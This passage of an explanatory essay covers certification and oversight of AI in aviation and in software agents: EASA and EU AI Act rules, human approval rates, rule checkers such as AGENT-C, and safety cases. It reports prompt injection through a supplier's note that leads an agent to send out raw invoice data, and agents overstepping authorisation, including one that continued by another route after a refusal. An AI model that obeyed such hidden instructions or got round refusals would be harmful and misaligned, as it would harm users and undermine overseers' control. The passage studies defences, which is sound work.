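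Some requirements are strict as written. EASA's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a slide presentation from November 2025, says that a Level 2 system must bear "no risk of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour, or manipulating the end user's behaviour". Nobody could demonstrate that a system carries no such risk, and a persuasive ranking of airports influences the pilot, so an assessor would have to decide how much influence is acceptable.

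Explanations can also weaken oversight. A crew that sees "longest runway, light wind, hospital nearby" may accept an airport more readily, even if the wind report is two hours old. The simulator trials therefore need to include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations, and a control group of crews who face the same situations without the assistant. The breast-screening researchers needed both of these to measure automation bias.

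### Article 14 and the American approach

EASA's proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses.

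*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The oversight duty in Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft on either date, because the Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. Article 108 instead requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI. The oversight duty will therefore apply to the diversion assistant through EASA's rules, when they are ready.

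At Level 3 it is less obvious who oversees the system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two kinds of oversight in EASA's draft. With remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, which requires the same assumptions about response times as a driver's takeover. With delegated oversight, an independent system does what a watchful person would have done. That system could be simple enough to verify, like the monitors in run-time assurance, so proofs might count for more at Level 3 than at Level 2. But it is debatable whether a second machine satisfies a law that requires human oversight.

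The FAA has so far published principles rather than a comparable set of requirements. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favors working within existing rules, starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. It distinguishes between AI that has finished learning and AI that continues to learn in service, because an authority can examine a fixed model once but would have to supervise a changing one. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, and treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible.

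EASA, by contrast, writes about teams and collaboration, which affects the evidence a manufacturer needs. If the diversion assistant is a tool, the manufacturer has to show that it works as specified and that pilots can use it. Calling it a teammate adds a requirement to show that the assistant and the pilots share an understanding of the situation, which is harder to define and measure. The FAA's approach is simpler, but whatever the FAA calls an assistant, pilots may rely on it as they would on a colleague.

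### No agreed pass mark

A manufacturer can compare a hardware failure rate with a limit such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Critics can fairly object that the requirements on human oversight have no such limit, so two assessors could disagree about the same trial. If six of 40 crews accept a bad recommendation, the acceptance rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. An assessor cannot determine whether 15% is low enough from the term "effective" oversight in the AI Act or a "realistic" human role in EASA's question.

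Authorities already assess similar cases without a numerical limit. Test pilots and human-factors specialists judge whether an ordinary cockpit display is clear and predictable. A fixed limit might also encourage manufacturers to choose easy scenarios. These arguments hold best for faults that an expert can see in a few sessions, such as a confusing label, and less well for gradual overreliance on an assistant that is nearly always right.

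One possible pass mark is that crews with the assistant perform worse than crews without it by no more than an agreed margin, as in the MASAI trial. If unaided crews choose an unsuitable airport 10% of the time and the margin is five percentage points, a trial with the usual statistical standards needs about 450 crews in each group. The Halden study had 14 crews. A wider margin would require fewer crews but could let a more harmful assistant pass.

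The question will matter more if EASA adopts another idea in its draft, net safety benefit. According to the blog post, an AI system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. To claim the lower level for the diversion assistant, the manufacturer would have to measure how crews decide with and without it. A trial too small to show whether pilots oversee the assistant properly would also be too small to justify the lower level.

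### Certifying decisions layer by layer

Authorities have traditionally certified aircraft and licensed pilots separately. When software takes over some of a pilot's decisions, neither process fully covers those decisions. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021), Michael Fisher and colleagues propose dividing such software into three layers and asking for different evidence about each.

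The lowest layer handles reactions, such as keeping the wings level, and existing certification methods cover it well. The middle layer follows explicit rules. If the diversion assistant could act alone, "never choose an airport beyond the available fuel" would belong here, and engineers could state the rule precisely and prove that the assistant obeys it. The top layer applies principles when the rules conflict or give no answer, for example when a sick passenger needs the nearest hospital but the weather there is poor. A pilot's training and licence are meant to prepare a person for such decisions.

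The division shows where proofs are most useful, and it keeps a theorem about fuel from being mistaken for evidence of good judgement. Its weakness is that all three layers may depend on the same learned component. If the network underestimates the landing distance, the system satisfies the rule and applies the principle sensibly, but still sends the aircraft to the wrong airport. Proving something about the top layer also requires someone to write down which considerations outweigh others, and experienced pilots may disagree about that.

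Fisher has since worked on how to use the results in the safety case. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) use a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. Above one radiation level it slows down, and above a higher one it stops and waits for recovery. In both modes it ignores its operator, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the operator responding correctly. But an operator who can see a safe way out cannot move the robot from the spot where the radiation is strongest.

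One model checker checks the robot's logic, and PRISM calculates mission probabilities. Software then turns the PRISM properties and results into linked claims in Goal Structuring Notation. If an engineer changes the model and a result changes, the software regenerates the affected part of the argument, which keeps outdated calculations out of the safety case. Engineers still have to link the results from the other model checker by hand.

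Abeywickrama and colleagues also propose attaching run-time monitors to claims that rest on assumptions. When the system's records contradict an assumption, the claim reopens for review. So far they have built only the part used during design, and their monitors concern sensors and control. For the diversion assistant, an airline could similarly monitor the claim that pilots check the landing distance before accepting an airport. If its records showed crews accepting the first suggestion within two seconds, the claim would reopen, although the proof about the program would still be valid.

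## Software agents that act with a person's approval

Unlike the diversion assistant, which only recommends an airport to the crew, a software agent also carries out what it recommends, sometimes after a person has clicked "approve". The agent is built around a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model reads a task and writes a request to use a tool, such as "edit this file" or "refund this order". Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. A coding agent may repeat this cycle hundreds of times in a session.

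An agent that sends payments can lose money within seconds. Its developer can have software enforce fixed rules, require a person to approve some actions, or do both. The developer can prove that the software enforces the rules, but has to measure how reliably the person rejects harmful actions.

### What a rule can settle

| Question before the agent acts | Can software settle it exactly? |
|---|---|
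| Is this account, address or file on the approved list? | Yes |
| Is the amount within the limit? | Yes |
| Did the customer prove their identity earlier? | Yes, from the record of earlier actions |
| Does this file contain only what the user agreed to share? | Partly |
| Is this what the user meant? | Not yet |

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all permitted. To catch such cases, they built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others. Legitimate totals come from the same rows, so the monitor must also consider how the agent made the file. It detected 89.2% of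 120 violations, and blocking actions on its alerts cut one agent's unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Nobody has a formula for what the user meant, so developers use another language model to judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic approver for the company's coding agent. The approver missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

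### A refund rule checked before every action

One shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and only after the customer has proved who they are. In temporal logic, this becomes

G (refund(*o*, *m*) → (*m* = paid(*o*) ∨ giftcard(*m*)) ∧ O verified(owner(*o*)))

where *o* is the order, *m* is the payment method for the refund, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and O means "at some earlier time".

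*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AGENT-C, a system that checks rules about the order of an agent's actions before each action. It keeps a history of the agent's actions, adds the proposed one, and passes the result to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If the proposed action would break a rule, AGENT-C withholds it and has the model try again.

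In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, attempted the refund even though its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. With AGENT-C, the solver detected the violation, and the agent refused the refund and referred the customer to a person.

The proof that this always works uses the same argument as for run-time assurance. The history starts empty, which breaks no rule, and AGENT-C adds an action only if the longer history still breaks none, so the model cannot produce a forbidden refund even if an attacker influences it. The backup is to refuse, which is nearly always safe.

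But refusing actions can't enforce a requirement about the future, such as "close every file you open", because the checker cannot make the model close the file. If the model stops before doing so, AGENT-C can only end the session with an error.

The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. For example, the published refund rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", although the policy requires an existing card, so it relies on the refund tool to reject cards that do not exist.

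Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the shop's records. Suppose the shop limits refunds to $1,000 a day and has already paid out $800. If two agents each propose a refund of $150 at the same moment, each check computes a total of $950 and passes, but the two refunds bring the actual total to $1,100.

They tested AGENT-C on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks, plus 17 hostile requests in each field. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were:

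| Tasks | Ordinary tasks with no rule broken | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Hostile requests that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, model alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Retail, with AGENT-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| Airline, model alone | 70.0% | 42.0% | 11.8% |
| Airline, with AGENT-C | 100% | 43.5% | 0% |

The perfect scores mainly confirm that the program does what the theorem requires. The more useful finding is that the agent completed slightly more tasks with the rules than without them, so the rules did not stop it from doing its job. Even so, more than half of the airline tasks failed. The checks also take time, and with a smaller open model they raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

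Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also translate the written retail policy into rules, and a small agent performed equally well with those rules. Someone would still have to check that each rule matches the policy, because the solver can't.

### The approver as a component

When rules cannot settle a request, a person can decide. In a fault tree, the rate of harm is then

rate of harmful requests × P(rules allow the request) × P(person approves, given that the rules allow it).

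Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. To measure how often people approve harmful requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, so requiring their approval would have removed about a seventh of the risk.

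The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose work was at risk. Anthropic was also explaining why it was replacing manual approval with its automatic approver, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

A developer could keep both the automatic approver and the human one, but the person would add little. The testers rejected only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automatic approver missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. As in breast screening, the cases that one reviewer misses tend to be harder for the other too.

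Better information helps. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval prompt contained.

| Contents of the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
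| The same facts, with their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. However, the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so there may have been no further benefit. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Their volunteers had good reason to be alert, since every second request was unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to real use.

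### When requests multiply

Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is a plausible explanation, though testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The usefulness of approval depends heavily on how often people reject dangerous requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes 16 seconds to review. If people reject 17% of the dangerous requests, they must review about 5,900 requests to stop one dangerous action, which takes 26 hours. If they reject 5%, they must review 20,000, which takes 89 hours. This probably helps explain why many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports on agents and file systems and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users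 had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

Repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limit.

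Asking people to write their own rules in advance might reduce the load of approving actions one by one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

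The people with their own rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but their setup blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. Fewer requests therefore do not guarantee more careful decisions. This result calls for some caution because Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules. Some of the "excessive" actions were also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have willingly accepted them.

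### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than individual actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed combining three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The refund checker is a small example, with the shop's records as its world model, the refund rule as its specification, and the solver as its verifier.

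The proposal is far more ambitious when the AI runs a power grid or designs a drug. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argued in 2024 that nobody has models of living things and societies detailed enough to rule out the harms that matter most. The earlier cases support him, at least about people. The designers of the robot that hands over a table leg did not predict how gently volunteers would pull on it, and that is much easier to predict than how a society will respond to a new technology.

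Supporters can answer that a world model may include uncertainty and still give a useful bound. For example, if between 0.1% and 1% of the invoices that pass a payment agent's checks are fraudulent, a proof can use the higher figure to show that at most 1% of the agent's payments are fraudulent. But somebody has to justify the 1% estimate, and fraudsters will change their methods once they learn what the agent checks.

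The best-known programme built on the proposal is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at ARIA, a British government research agency. It set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. General AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme would extend the tools themselves instead. ARIA's revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* moves £18 million away from adapting AI models.

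Now that Dalrymple no longer leads the programme, it is turning towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. These are sensible places to start because programs and circuits can be described much more exactly than people can. For the same reason, success there would not answer Dickson's objection.

### Statistical certificates for opaque models

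A developer who cannot prove anything about a large model can still test a sample of its behaviour. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority first set a maximum failure probability, δ, and a range of input disturbances, ε. A tool called RoMA then estimates the failure rate without access to the model's inner workings, and the model passes if the upper bound of that estimate is no higher than δ. Fixing δ publicly in advance prevents a developer from choosing a limit that its product already meets.

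RoMA takes an input that the model handles correctly and makes many randomly altered copies of it. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set confidence threshold. It can estimate this rate even if no such failure occurred in the sample. On the small ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact results and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

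RoMA's assumption of a bell curve often fails for language models. In tests with random typing errors, its estimates were close to the exact values (94.44% against an exact 94.61% in one case), but its formal guarantee no longer applied. The authority would then have to accept an estimate without a guarantee or choose a different range of disturbances for which the assumption holds. A range chosen for that reason could leave out the errors that users actually make.

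Very low failure rates are another problem. Levy and Perl illustrate their method with a car's emergency-braking camera and adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, though they did not test a real braking system. To combine results from many images, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of samples needed to estimate an average within a margin *t* at 99% confidence as

*n* = ln(100)/(2*t*²).

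For a margin of 10⁻⁹, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take roughly 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. A margin of one percentage point needs only about 23,000 images, so the method is practical for modest claims.

The certificate also covers only random disturbances. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice chooses wording that works, so a payment agent that very rarely fails under random errors could still be easy to deceive. The refund checker does not have this weakness for the rule it enforces.

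### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, have to support claims that are too broad to capture in one number, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe". Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a safety case could argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Anthropic's 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 combines several kinds of evidence in this way. It concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible, which is a judgement rather than a calculated bound.

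Anthropic's argument for automatic approval is narrower and easier to check. Anthropic mainly claims that the automatic approver is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Besides the experiment with paid testers, it cites 720 attempts to hijack its agent with hidden instructions, none of which succeeded against its newest models. By the 3/*n* rule, the success rate would be below about 0.4%. However, the attempts were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios. If each scenario always succeeds or always fails, the bound is closer to 4%.

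Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. The comparison is limited because another AI model graded the harm and because users often choose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The evidence supports using automatic approval for routine work, but it is a low standard to be safer than an inattentive person. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

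A statistical certificate could support one branch of a safety case, such as the claim that a model reliably recognises a certain type of dangerous request. The safety case must also justify its assumptions about everything outside the model, including who can change the rules, how many requests each person reviews, and what the agent can reach if a control fails. Incidents in 2026 showed that an agent assumed to be isolated may not be. A developer who relies on isolation needs evidence that it holds for the system in use, and a reason to expect that the remaining controls would still work without it.
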